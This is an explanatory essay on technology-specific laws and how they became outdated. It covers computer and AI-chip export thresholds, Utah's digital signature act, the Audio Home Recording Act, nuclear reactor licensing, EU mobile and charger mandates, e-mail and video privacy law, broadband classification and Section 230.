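In December 2005 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement accepted a new measure, Adjusted Peak Performance, which the United States and Japan had proposed. The United States adopted it on 24 April 2006. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) explains that MTOPS had come to overrate machines built from ordinary processors compared with vector supercomputers, whose processors apply one operation to a long list of numbers at once. MTOPS had also become hard to calculate. Some exporters needed a manufacturer's confidential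 design details, and experts could still disagree about the result.

The new formula counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of at least 64 bits, which scientific simulations need for precision. For each processor, the exporter multiplies the operations it can finish in one clock cycle by the number of cycles per second, to get a rate R. The exporter then multiplies R by a weight W, which is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other, and adds the results:

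APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

The new licence threshold for tier 3 countries was 0.75 weighted teraflops (WT), or 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second.

The Bureau's worked examples show that the formula adds processors together only when specially designed hardware connects them. An ordinary processor of the time ran at 2.6 billion cycles per second and finished two operations per cycle, so its rate was 5.2 billion operations per second, or 0.0052 trillion. Multiplying by 0.3 gives 0.00156 WT. A Cray XT3 supercomputer with 1,024 of these processors scores 1.6 WT, more than twice the licence threshold. But a cluster of four-processor servers that use similar processors and are linked by Ethernet, a standard type of network, scores 0.00624 WT, however many servers it has.

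Officials gave up on controlling ordinary clusters and concentrated on specialised machines, which few companies could supply. This made the rule more workable, but the score no longer measured how much computing power a buyer had.

GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) again found that officials could not document why they had chosen 0.75 WT over other figures. Since 2002 Commerce had licensed 29 computers with extensive conditions, and 28 of them would no longer have needed a licence under that threshold. The Defense Department replied that analysing every military use was impractical and that a computer lasts only three to six years. GAO answered that a computer the American government no longer found useful might still be useful to another country's military.

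The government took more than ten years to replace MTOPS after a 1995 Stanford University study for the Commerce and Defense Departments called it a poor basis for export controls. The statute probably explains less of the delay than Commerce suggested, because the President changed the unit in a February 2006 report to Congress, and GAO's account of the change mentions no amendment to the act.

### AI chips and the data-transfer limit

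The 2006 formula was poorly suited to AI, which mostly uses arithmetic on numbers of 16 bits or fewer. When the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted China's access to AI chips on 7 October 2022, it wrote two new criteria. The first was a processing score, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The limit was 4,800, the score of a chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The second was the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, and the limit was 600 gigabytes per second. Training a large AI model takes thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another, so this criterion was an attempt to deal with clusters, which the earlier formulas had handled badly.

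A chip needed a licence only if it reached both limits. The A100, made by the leading AI chipmaker Nvidia, scored about 5,000 and transferred 600 gigabytes per second. Within weeks of the rule, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, nearly the same chip with its transfer rate cut to 400. It later made the H800, a similarly modified version of its faster H100. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

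A year after the first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security revised the criteria in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It dropped the data-transfer test, so a processing score of 4,800 was enough to require a licence. For chips with lower scores, it added a test of performance density, which is the processing score divided by the chip's area. Without this test, a company could have avoided the limit by selling one powerful design as several smaller chips. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a note by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, adds that exporters had to notify the government about certain chips just below the limit, and that the rule exempted chips for consumer products.

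Nvidia responded with the H20, which fell below the new limits. Its processing score was about a seventh of the H100's, but it had fast memory, which matters a great deal for running a trained model (inference). In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 as well, and that summer the government agreed to grant licences.

The MTOPS limit became outdated because computers everywhere got faster. The AI-chip criteria were also weak because a company that knows the exact limit can design a product to fall just under it. Regulators revised these criteria much faster than the MTOPS limit, partly because no statute fixed the number. But with each revision, chip designers learned exactly where the new limit was.

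### The position in late 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security kept changing its chip controls. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) amended them that December. The following month, its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, revised them again and added a control on the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of some advanced AI models. In May 2025, a new administration announced that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule, which the government never enforced.

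In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security loosened its policy on exporting advanced chips to China. It had presumed that it would refuse licences, but it would now consider each application for a chip with a processing score below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It gave Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X scores about 20,900, so the new limit is just above a particular product's score, as the 28,000 MTOPS limit was in 2000. A chip must now be under both limits to qualify, so slowing down one feature, as the A800 did, no longer helps if the other is over the limit.

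Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in a Bureau press release that controls "should evolve with changes in technology". The new limit is more than four times the 2022 limit of 4,800, although chips between the two still need a licence. The rule also capped a company's exports to China at half the volume it sells to American customers. CNAS (2026), a Washington research group, estimated that China could still buy up to 850,000 H200s.

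These rules governed where companies could send chips, but a Chinese firm could also rent computing power from a data centre in another country. In May, guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that chips meant for a company with a Chinese parent needed a licence wherever that company was. The guidance did not settle what happened when a data centre without a Chinese parent bought the chips and sold Chinese customers remote access to them.

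The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that remotely supply significant amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, which include China. This requirement does not cover commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products. Exporters also need a licence to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company or belongs to one. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to get the new licences, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

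The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) explains that the rules changed because cloud computing had made it increasingly possible to use American chips remotely. Changing the processing score could not have fixed that, because the old rules assumed that a company had to possess a chip to use it. The new rule depends much more on who the customer is, as the encryption rules did after January 2000, although technical limits still determine which chips count as advanced. Data centres and exporters must now find out whether companies in the embargoed countries own or control their customers, directly or indirectly.

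## What happened to laws that required one technical solution?

The export limits restricted what companies could sell abroad. Some other laws required people to use a particular technique, or made its use a condition of a legal benefit. These laws relied on legislators or regulators picking a suitable technique, and on that technique staying suitable.

### Utah's digital signatures

The governor of Utah signed the Utah Digital Signature Act on 9 March 1995. Biddle's *Misplaced Priorities* calls the act "complex and ambitious". It was the world's first comprehensive statute of its kind, according to Deseret News' *Utah law making digital waves around world*, and other governments and large companies soon contacted the state about it.

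The Act relied on public-key cryptography. A signer generates two linked keys, keeps the private one secret and uses it to compute a signature from the text of a document. Anyone with the public key can check that the matching private key produced the signature and that nobody has altered the text since. This check doesn't show whose key it is, so the Act provided for certification authorities, businesses that would confirm a customer's identity and issue a certificate linking that person to a public key. Online databases called repositories would hold the certificates. Authorities could operate without a state licence, but the main legal benefits depended on having one. A signature backed by a licensed authority counted as a written one, and the authority was liable only up to a limit stated in the certificate.

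One supporter told Government Technology that national banks would certify high-value signatures for a high fee, while a local body shop might certify low-value ones. But few businesses applied for licences, and ordinary people had little reason to buy a certificate. The Act had also required the state's Division of Corporations and Commercial Code to act as a certification authority. The Utah Legislature's *An Act Relating to Digital Signatures* (2000) made this optional by changing "shall" to "may".

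According to FindLaw's *Public Key Infrastructures and "Digital Signature" Legislation*, early critics feared that such laws would discourage later inventions and tie electronic commerce to the few companies that owned the patents on public-key cryptography. The Utah Act endorsed a particular certificate format, X.509. Later laws in other states dropped the endorsement but kept the same model. The patent worry faded because the best-known patent, on the RSA method, expired in 2000.

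By then lawmakers had a neutral alternative. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law for states that the Uniform Law Commission published in 1999, treats any "electronic sound, symbol, or process" as a signature if a person attaches it to a record and intends to sign. The federal Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act of 2000 forbids anyone to deny a signature legal effect merely because it is electronic, and it generally stops states from favouring one signing technology. Britain had taken this approach in its Interpretation Act of 1889, which, according to Slaw's *Prescribing Technology by Law*, listed several ways of writing, including printing and photography, and then added any other way of showing words visibly.

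Utah adopted the model law in 2000 but kept the Digital Signature Act, so the state had two signature laws for six years. Clicking an "I agree" button could satisfy the newer one. The Utah Legislature's *S.B. 20* repealed all 29 sections of the older one and had to amend 12 provisions elsewhere, including one on how nonprofit corporations sign electronic filings, which it switched to the newer law. The governor signed the bill on 10 March 2006 and it took effect on 1 May, according to the National Notary Association's *UT Senate Bill 20*.

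The technique Utah required is still in use. Secure websites identify themselves with X.509 certificates, the format the state chose. The legislators misjudged whether people would go to the trouble of using certificates to sign ordinary contracts when they could already type a name at the end of an e-mail. Most of the Act's failure therefore came from a defect in its original design.

### The copy-limiting system and the MP3 player

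The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which Congress wrote for digital tape, failed because technology changed. Ordinary cassettes lose sound quality each time a copy is copied, but a digital copy of a copy is still almost perfect. The Act therefore required digital audio recorders to include the Serial Copy Management System, or an equivalent. The recorder used codes in the recording to detect whether it was playing an original or a copy. Owners could make any number of copies from an original, but the recorder would not copy a copy. Makers and importers also had to pay royalties, which went to the music industry.

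In 1998 Diamond Multimedia began selling the Rio, a portable player that held about an hour of music as MP3 files. MP3 compression shrinks an audio file to about a twelfth of its size, which had made it practical to send songs over the internet. The Rio had no copy-limiting system, and Diamond paid no royalties. The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) asked a federal court to stop sales of the Rio, lost, and appealed.

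In *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc*, Judge O'Scannlain (1999) explained that the Act covered only a "digital audio recording device", meaning one whose recording function had the primary purpose of copying a "digital musical recording" for private use, either directly or from a transmission such as a radio broadcast. A digital musical recording had to be a physical object containing only sounds and material incidental to them, and objects containing computer programs were excluded.

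A compact disc or a digital tape counts as a digital musical recording, but the Rio copied from a computer's hard drive. A hard drive did not count because it also holds word processors, databases and other programs, so the Rio did not copy a digital musical recording directly.

The remaining question was whether the Rio copied from transmissions. The RIAA argued that it did so "indirectly", because someone could record a song from the radio, load it onto a computer and move it to the Rio. The court rejected this reading because the Act would then restrict second-hand recordings of broadcasts but not direct ones, which made little sense. It held that the device itself had to be able to record from a transmission. The Rio could only take files from a computer through a cable, so the Act did not cover it.

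The computer was outside the Act too, because its primary purpose was not to copy music. The lower court had worried that any manufacturer could now escape the law by passing music through a computer. The appeals court accepted that this might be true but thought Congress had left the gap deliberately. A 1992 Senate report acknowledged that computers could copy music and still excluded them. Diamond, which won the case, submitted a sworn statement from a participant in the negotiations that the exclusion was part of a bargain, without which the computer industry would have opposed the bill. The statement is consistent with the Senate report.

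Forcing the Rio to include the copy-limiting system would have achieved nothing anyway. MP3 files generally carried no copyright codes, and the technical rules required a recorder to treat any music without codes as an original, so a Rio with the system would have accepted the same files. O'Scannlain noted that because the Rio could not send files to any other device, it allowed less copying without the system than the system permitted.

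Excluding computers did record companies little harm in 1992, because a single compact disc filled hundreds of floppy discs and even one song took hours to download. Compression and faster connections then made computers the main way to copy music. Wording that covered any machine that copies music would have included the Rio, but also every personal computer, and the bill might not have passed. Apple and others later sold hundreds of millions of MP3 players without the system. Congress has never fixed the Act, and in 2020 another appeals court held that it did not cover car stereos that copied compact discs onto a hard drive either.

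### Reactors that do not use water

The Atomic Energy Commission issued Part 50, the main American regulation for licensing nuclear reactors, in 1956. Regulators later filled it with requirements specific to light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the core and to slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Nearly all American power reactors are of this type.

The Commission knew that other designs existed. It wrote its General Design Criteria of 1971 as minimum requirements for water-cooled plants and only as guidance for other types, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over licensing in 1975. The regulations still contained this limit in August 2026, according to a copy on CustomsMobile. An NRC report concluded that slightly more than half of the criteria could apply to other reactors and that the rest needed changing or replacing.

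TerraPower, which wants to build a sodium-cooled reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming, had to request four exemptions with its application in March 2024. One was from Part 50's requirement to analyse how the emergency cooling system would perform after a loss of coolant, using criteria written for light-water reactors. TerraPower's *Regulatory Exemptions* (2024) explains that the company could not perform this analysis because its reactor removes heat from the core without injecting coolant.

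TerraPower also sought an exemption from a numerical limit. Plants can store fuel without alarms for accidental chain reactions if they meet several conditions, including that uranium-235 makes up no more than 5 percent of the uranium in fresh fuel. TerraPower's fuel contains up to nearly 20 percent. The company argued that the cap existed to prevent accidental chain reactions and that its calculations would show directly that they would be prevented. To grant an exemption, the NRC must find that it is lawful, creates no undue risk, and is justified by special circumstances, such as when following the rule would not serve the rule's purpose.

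The NRC has since approved construction of the plant. The agency says its staff finished the technical review in under 18 months, and that this was its first approval in more than 40 years of a reactor not cooled by ordinary water. The old rules were therefore an obstacle that a well-funded company could get past. They also do not explain the whole 40-year gap, since American utilities ordered no new reactors of any kind for decades after 1978.

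In 2019 Congress ordered the NRC to write, by the end of 2027, a framework that would suit any reactor technology. The resulting rule, Part 53, appeared in the Federal Register on 30 March 2026 and took effect on 29 April (NRC, *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors*, 2026). Applicants can use either Part 53 or the older rules. The NRC (2026) says those who choose Part 53 will no longer need exemptions from requirements written for light-water reactors.

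Under Part 53, the applicant has to estimate how failures could happen, how likely they are and what they would cause, and then show that the design is safe enough. The older rules require safety systems to work despite the failure of any single component. Part 53 replaces that test with an overall analysis of reliability and backup protection. It also lets several barriers together contain radioactive material, where the older approach relied on one containment structure. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that this freedom brings more analytical work, because an applicant can no longer rely on meeting a list of fixed requirements.

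It is still uncertain whether Part 53 will be faster than the old rules. An NRC official expects design reviews to take 18 months or less and application costs to fall by half or more, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026), but TerraPower's review took less than 18 months under the old rules. Some developers had called earlier drafts of Part 53 unusable. NRC staff expect eight applicants between 2027 and 2029, according to an NRC supporting statement. In October 2026, they finished the safety review of four gas-cooled reactors in Texas. They conducted it under Part 50, according to the NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation* (2026). The developer had applied before Part 53 existed.

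The rules are still changing. On 1 July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed to rewrite much of the older framework too, in a 553-page document. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the proposal also covers Part 53. Announcing it, the agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, said that the regulations "have not kept pace with new technologies and our energy needs", according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). In October the NRC amended Parts 50 and 53 so that applicants can draw on earlier government approvals of demonstration reactors. Congress ordered a replacement in 2019, but the NRC had been exploring one since the mid-2000s, so the change took about twenty years counting from then.

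### One mobile network and one charging port

Two European laws that favoured a single technical solution have a better record. In 1987 Europe's mobile phone networks used incompatible analogue systems, so a phone bought in one country often did not work in another. That June the European Community told its member states to reserve part of the 900 megahertz radio band for one digital service by 1991, and to plan for it to take over the whole band as demand grew.

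The directive described the service without specifying its radio technique. Networks had to follow a common specification, carry calls digitally and serve customers from every other member state. Europe's telephone administrations were already writing that specification, GSM, and in September 1987 operators from 13 countries signed an agreement to build networks with it. The first networks opened in the early 1990s, and GSM then spread far beyond Europe.

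It is hard to say how much of this came from the directive, because the operators had strong reasons to cooperate anyway. But they needed common frequencies to run a common service, and only governments could supply those. The reservation also had a drawback. American regulators let operators choose their own digital systems, which left the country with several incompatible networks but gave operators the chance to show that a newer technique, CDMA, worked. Third-generation (3G) networks, including Europe's, later used a form of CDMA.

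The directive reserving the 900 megahertz band for GSM became outdated when 3G arrived. European operators ran 3G at higher frequencies, but they also wanted to use the 900 megahertz band because its signals travel farther and pass through walls better. In 2007 the European Commission proposed repealing the directive. Members of the European Parliament worried that companies already holding 900 megahertz frequencies would gain an unfair advantage, and in September 2009 the EU amended the directive instead. The amendment opened the band to the European 3G system and to others that could operate alongside GSM. The Commission listed the permitted systems in a separate decision, which it could change without a new directive, and it added 4G systems in 2011.

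The newer common-charger law explicitly requires a specific connector. Since 28 December 2024, phones, tablets, cameras, headphones and several other kinds of portable device sold in the EU must have a USB-C port if they can charge by cable. Laptops followed on 28 April 2026. Apple had argued that a mandatory connector would hold back innovation, but it moved the iPhone to USB-C in 2023, before the deadline.

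The connector and its technical standards are in an annex, which the Commission can amend by delegated act to keep up with technology and the market. In 2023, before the duty applied, the Commission used this power to update the annex's references to the USB standards. The EU had good reason to expect another change, because phone makers had agreed in 2009, at the Commission's urging, to use micro-USB, and USB-C appeared only five years later. A statute that named micro-USB and had no updating clause would have kept the worse port in place until legislators amended it.

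The charger law has applied for less than two years, and most manufacturers were adopting USB-C without it, so there is little evidence yet of its effects. The Commission can switch the requirement to a better connector once one exists, but companies have less reason to develop one if they cannot sell devices that use it.

### What the successes shared

Both European laws dealt with products that are more useful when everyone chooses the same one. A slightly inferior port that fits every cable can be better for buyers than a superior port that fits one brand. That reason for requiring a single design does not apply to reactors, since a sodium-cooled plant in Wyoming does not have to work with a water-cooled plant in another state. In both European cases, industry had also largely settled on the technique before lawmakers required it, whereas Utah legislated for a market that did not yet exist.

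Compatibility alone was not enough. The American copy-limiting system also needed every machine in the chain to support it, and Congress left out computers. The EU could also loosen its requirements when better technology appeared, though this took a new directive for GSM and only a delegated act for USB-C.

Even a law with these features could back the wrong product. In 1990 the Community reserved frequencies for ERMES, a common European paging system, much as it had for GSM. Pagers also benefit from working across borders, and the industry had helped to write the standard. But customers bought GSM phones, which could receive text messages, and few operators built ERMES networks. The EU repealed the reservation in December 2005.

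## What happened to early internet and electronic privacy law?

A law can depend on the technology of its day even if it doesn't require a particular device or set a technical limit. In the 1980s and 1990s, Congress sorted electronic services into categories modelled on existing businesses, such as dial-up bulletin boards, video rental shops and telephone companies, and gave each category its own duties. Later businesses combined these functions or fell between the categories, so courts and agencies had to decide which category each belonged in.

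### E-mail older than 180 days

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 extended wiretapping law to electronic messages in transit and created weaker rules for stored ones. The rules for stored messages distinguish between an "electronic communication service," which carries messages between people, and a "remote computing service," which stores or processes customers' data. In 1986, remote computing services mostly worked for businesses that had no large computer of their own.

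Under the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, police need a warrant, based on a judge's finding of probable cause, to get a message that an electronic communication service has stored for 180 days or less. For an older message, they can instead use a subpoena, which no judge has to approve, or a court order, which requires only reasonable grounds to believe that the message is relevant to an investigation. They must notify the customer if they use either of these, but the law lets them delay the notice.

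The 180-day limit made some sense when people dialled into a provider's computer to collect their mail. Bob Goodlatte, then chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, recalled in the Congressional Record's *Email Privacy Act* (2016) that storage in 1986 was "finite and expensive". Kevin Yoder, who sponsored a reform bill, said that lawmakers had assumed a message left on a server was abandoned, "like trash on a street corner", according to The Intercept's *Email Privacy Bill Passes House Unanimously* (2016). A House committee in 1986 reasoned more carefully that a message left that long resembled a business record held by a third party, which the police could already get with a subpoena. Free webmail made the assumption of abandonment outdated. Google launched Gmail in 2004 with a gigabyte of storage for each user, and people stopped deleting their mail.

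The categories had caused problems earlier, in *Steve Jackson Games, Inc. v. United States Secret Service* (1994). The Secret Service had seized a computer that ran an electronic bulletin board and held 162 private messages that the recipients had not yet read. The publisher Steve Jackson Games, its owner and three users argued that anyone who takes a message before it arrives has intercepted it. The Fifth Circuit rejected this because Congress had defined a "wire communication", such as a telephone call, to include any stored recording of it, but had left storage out of the definition of "electronic communication", which covers e-mail.

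So the police needed a wiretap order to get a stored voicemail but only a warrant for a stored e-mail. A wiretap order is much harder to obtain. It is available only for certain crimes, lasts at most thirty days and requires officers to avoid collecting irrelevant conversations. The trial court had already awarded the four individuals $1,000 each under the rules for stored messages, while the wiretapping law would have given them at least $10,000 each. Congress removed the difference in 2001 by lowering the protection of voicemail to the level of e-mail.

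The definition of "electronic storage" also left the status of opened email unclear. It covers temporary storage on the way to the recipient and copies kept for backup, and a message that someone has read and left on the server may be neither. The federal appeals court for the western states treated such messages as backups in 2004, but South Carolina's highest court disagreed in 2012.

The decision that did most to repair the Act was *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a fraud case in the Sixth Circuit. Investigators had made Steven Warshak's e-mail provider hand over about 27,000 of his messages without a warrant and without telling him. The court held that customers can reasonably expect their e-mail to be private, as they can with letters and telephone calls. EPIC's *Federal Appeals Court Finds A "Reasonable Expectation of Privacy" in Email* (2010) reports that the court therefore found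 the Act unconstitutional to the extent that it let the government obtain e-mail without a warrant.

The ruling did not keep Warshak's messages out of his own trial, because the agents had relied on the Act in good faith. It bound courts only in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. But the Justice Department began to seek warrants for e-mail in criminal cases nationwide, and large providers refused to hand over messages without them. The 180-day limit lost most of its practical effect, although Congress had not changed it.

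### A repair that everyone supported

In April 2016 the House of Representatives voted 419 to 0 to replace the old rules with a warrant requirement for all stored messages, regardless of their age, the type of provider or whether anyone had opened them. The committee had already debated an exception for civil agencies, which the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted because it cannot get criminal warrants. According to John Conyers, the committee's senior Democrat, members quickly agreed that such an exception was unworkable, unconstitutional or both.

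The bill failed in the Senate because of an amendment on a different subject. John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, proposed letting the FBI use national security letters, which don't need a judge's approval, to get people's browsing histories and records of whom they e-mailed. The bill's Senate sponsors, a Republican and a Democrat, called the amendment a "poison pill" and withdrew the bill from committee, according to CIO's *A popular cloud privacy bill stalls in the Senate*. Cornyn replied that he supported the warrant requirement and that most of the committee supported his amendment. The bill's popularity had made it a good place to attach a proposal that might not have passed alone. *Warshak* had probably also made the bill less urgent, since the police were already getting warrants.

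The House passed the reform unanimously again in the next Congress, according to Next TV's *House Passes Email Privacy Act*, but it never became law. The 180-day limit and the two categories of provider were still in the text in mid-2026, according to Counsel Stack's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*. Congress has amended this section in more than a dozen laws since 1986, most recently in 2018, so it has had many chances to remove the limit.

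The definition of a remote computing service has also become outdated. It covers only messages that the provider may not read for any purpose except storage or processing. Google scanned Gmail messages to choose advertisements until 2017, so Gmail may not have qualified on a literal reading. It is unclear what rule would then have applied to old messages.

### From video shops to tracking pixels

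Congress passed the Video Privacy Protection Act in 1988 in response to a leak. After President Reagan nominated Robert Bork to the Supreme Court in 1987, a video shop clerk gave a reporter a list of 146 films that Bork had rented (Kunzelman, 2026, *Blockbuster-era law governing privacy of video rentals gets a fresh look*). Under the Act, a "video tape service provider" may not disclose what a consumer has watched unless the consumer consents. The Act allows damages of $2,500 per violation, which have attracted many class actions (law.co.il, 2026, *U.S. Supreme Court Will Hear an Appeal*).

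The Video Privacy Protection Act's category of "video tape service provider" has outlasted the video cassette. Congress defined it as a business that rents, sells or delivers "prerecorded video cassette tapes or similar audio visual materials". In 2012 a federal court in California let customers' lawsuit against the streaming service Hulu proceed, because it read "similar" as referring to the content, not how it is delivered. After lobbying by Netflix, Congress amended the Act in early 2013 to let customers consent online and up to two years in advance, but kept the wording about cassettes.

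The recent lawsuits concern websites that show video and share data about their visitors. Many sites contain the Meta Pixel, code that reports visitors' activity to Facebook's owner, Meta. Michael Salazar subscribed to an online newsletter from 247Sports, a sports news site owned by Paramount. He alleges that the site sent Meta his viewing history while he was logged into Facebook, according to *From Blockbuster to Browser*, a note by the law firm Faegre Drinker.

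The Supreme Court agreed in January 2026 to decide whether Salazar is a "consumer" under the Act, a term that includes any "subscriber of goods or services from a video tape service provider" (*Salazar v. Paramount Global*, 2026). Two appeals courts have held that any goods or services count, which would include a newsletter. Two others, including the one that ruled against Salazar, have held that the goods or services must be audiovisual.

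At the hearing on 14 October 2026, Justice Samuel Alito asked why so many trial judges had rejected the literal reading. Salazar's lawyer answered that judges were reluctant to believe Congress had meant what it wrote. Paramount argued that running a free news site is a completely different business from renting out cassettes. Justice Elena Kagan told the company it could simply ask for consent or stop selling private information.

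Reporters disagreed about which way the justices were leaning. Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Is Leaning Toward a Digital Privacy Victory*, expected Salazar to win, while Law360's *Justices Appear Wary Of Broad Reach For Video Privacy Law* emphasised that several justices worried about a flood of lawsuits. The Court had not ruled by 26 November, when its list of the term's decisions, *Opinions of the Court* (2026), contained only two other cases. A ruling is likely by the summer of 2027.

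Even then, other parts of the Act will be in dispute. ZwillGen's *Supreme Court to Decide if Newsletter Subscribers are VPPA "Consumers"* (2026), another law firm's note, explains that courts also disagree about which businesses count as providers and whether data from cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise a browser, identifies a person. In 2025 the appeals court in New York held that data identifies someone only if an ordinary person could use it to identify them. Most people could not interpret the strings of code that a pixel sends. That court is one of the two that define "consumer" broadly, so a newsletter subscriber there can qualify as a consumer but still lose because the data does not identify them.

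The Act's purpose still matters, since a person's viewing history is as revealing as it was in 1987. But its penalty suits a case in which a shop clerk leaks one customer's records. A website that shared the data of a million subscribers could owe $2.5 billion for just one violation per subscriber. Judges who find that sum absurd have a reason to read the Act's definitions narrowly, which may explain some of the rulings that Salazar's lawyer complained about.

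### Classifying broadband

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 divided communications into two categories. The provider of a "telecommunications service" charges the public a fee to carry information of the customer's choosing, unchanged, between points the customer chooses. Telephone companies, the standard example, are common carriers, which must serve everyone on reasonable terms. An "information service" offers a way to store, retrieve or process information by means of telecommunications, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has much less power over it.

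The two categories fitted the dial-up internet well. A telephone company provided the line, and a separate company such as America Online provided e-mail and web pages over it. Cable companies then began selling the connection, e-mail and other features in one subscription. Neither definition named a wire or device, and the definition of a telecommunications service applied regardless of the facilities used. But Congress had assumed that customers would buy the line and the service separately.

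| Year | Who decided | Classification of broadband |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Appeals court | Cable broadband includes a telecommunications service |
| 2002 | FCC | Cable broadband is an information service |
| 2003 | Appeals court | Cable broadband includes a telecommunications service |
| 2005 | Supreme Court | Accepts the FCC's 2002 view |
| 2015 | FCC | Telecommunications service |
| 2016 | Appeals court | Accepts the FCC's 2015 view |
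| 2017 | FCC | Information service |
| 2019 | Appeals court | Accepts the FCC's 2017 view |
| 2024 | FCC | Telecommunications service |
| 2025 | Appeals court | Information service |

For much of the early 2000s, the FCC also classified internet access over telephone lines differently from access by cable, so neighbours with similar service could have providers under different rules. In 2005, it gave telephone companies the same lighter treatment as cable companies.

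In 2014, an appeals court ruled on the FCC's net neutrality rules, which barred broadband companies from blocking websites or discriminating among them. The court held that the rules treated the companies as common carriers, which the FCC could not do while it classified them as information services. The FCC reclassified broadband the following year.

Supporters of classifying broadband as a telecommunications service argue that customers pay for a connection that carries data unchanged, and get their e-mail and films from other companies. Opponents point out that providers also look up website addresses and store copies of popular pages close to customers, and that both involve processing information. Supporters reply that these functions only help run the network, and that the Act makes an exception for such functions.

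In 2005, the Supreme Court found the word "offer" ambiguous and, under a doctrine known as *Chevron*, accepted the FCC's interpretation because it was reasonable. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, arguing that cable companies offer telecommunications just as a pizzeria that delivers offers delivery. *Chevron* also allowed the FCC to adopt the opposite interpretation later, and courts upheld such reversals in 2016 and 2019. Each of the FCC's decisions since 2002 matched the preference of the president's party, with Republicans favoring the information service classification and Democrats the telecommunications one. Broadband became faster in those years, but the features in dispute hardly changed.

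In June 2024 the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* and told judges to find the best reading of a statute themselves. On 2 January 2025 the Sixth Circuit struck down the FCC's 2024 net neutrality rules. It reasoned that broadband is an information service because broadband companies offer customers at least the capability to retrieve information, even when someone else created and stored it. In August 2025 the groups that had defended the rules decided not to appeal.

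### Section 230

Section 230, which Congress passed as part of the same 1996 act, has needed much less reclassification. Congress was responding to two New York cases about defamatory posts. In 1991 a federal court had treated the online service CompuServe, which did not review posts, like a bookshop that is not liable for books it hasn't read. In 1995 a state court treated Prodigy as a publisher because it removed some offensive posts. A service that removed offensive posts therefore risked more liability than one that left everything up.

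Congressmen Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden wrote Section 230 to remove that risk. It bars anyone from treating an "interactive computer service" as the publisher or speaker of information that another person provided. The definition covers any service that gives multiple users access to a computer server. Courts have applied it to search engines, social networks, online marketplaces and dating apps, most of which barely existed or did not exist in 1996.

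Good drafting explains much of Section 230's durability. The law depends on who created the content, a question that applies to both bulletin boards and video apps. Congress also used one wide category with one legal consequence, so there is rarely a dispute over how to classify a new service. Broadband companies, by contrast, had to be classified as either common carriers or almost unregulated services, which gave them good reason to fight over the classification.

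But a rule can still apply to new services after the reason for it is gone. In 1997 an appeals court held that America Online was not liable for hoax advertisements mocking the Oklahoma City bombing, even though the man they named had complained and was receiving death threats. The ruling gave services that ignore complaints the same protection as those that moderate carefully, although Cox and Wyden had wanted to encourage moderation. In 2008 another appeals court wrote that the internet was no longer a fragile new means of communication. Justice Clarence Thomas has argued since 2020 that courts gave the companies far more immunity than the law's text supports.

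In Salvador's terms, this would make Section 230 a rule that works as written but now does more harm than good, though people who value open online speech would disagree. Its survival is weak evidence for either side, because the two parties have wanted to change it in opposite directions. Many Republicans think platforms remove too much, and many Democrats think they remove too little. Congress has made one substantial exception to the law, which it passed in 2018 to address sex trafficking.

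Recommendation algorithms have also made it less certain when Section 230 protects platforms. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that Facebook kept its immunity when its algorithms recommended other people's posts. In 2024 a different appeals court held that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own speech, in a case about a ten-year-old girl who died after the app showed her a video of a choking "challenge". The Supreme Court heard a case on the issue in 2023 but decided it on other grounds.

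Generative AI raises a more basic problem because the system writes the text itself. Section 230 does not protect anyone who is "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information". When a chatbot invents a criminal accusation against a real person, nobody else has provided it. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at the 2023 hearing that such content would not be protected, and Cox and Wyden have said they did not intend to protect it.

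A company could still argue that the law covers its chatbot. The law expressly covers software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", which could describe a chatbot that summarises a web page. The company could also argue that its model only recombines what other people wrote, or that the user's prompt produced the harmful answer. These arguments are stronger when the answer repeats a source closely. Courts have generally asked whether a service materially contributed to what made the content unlawful, and a model that adds a false claim to an accurate source has probably done so.

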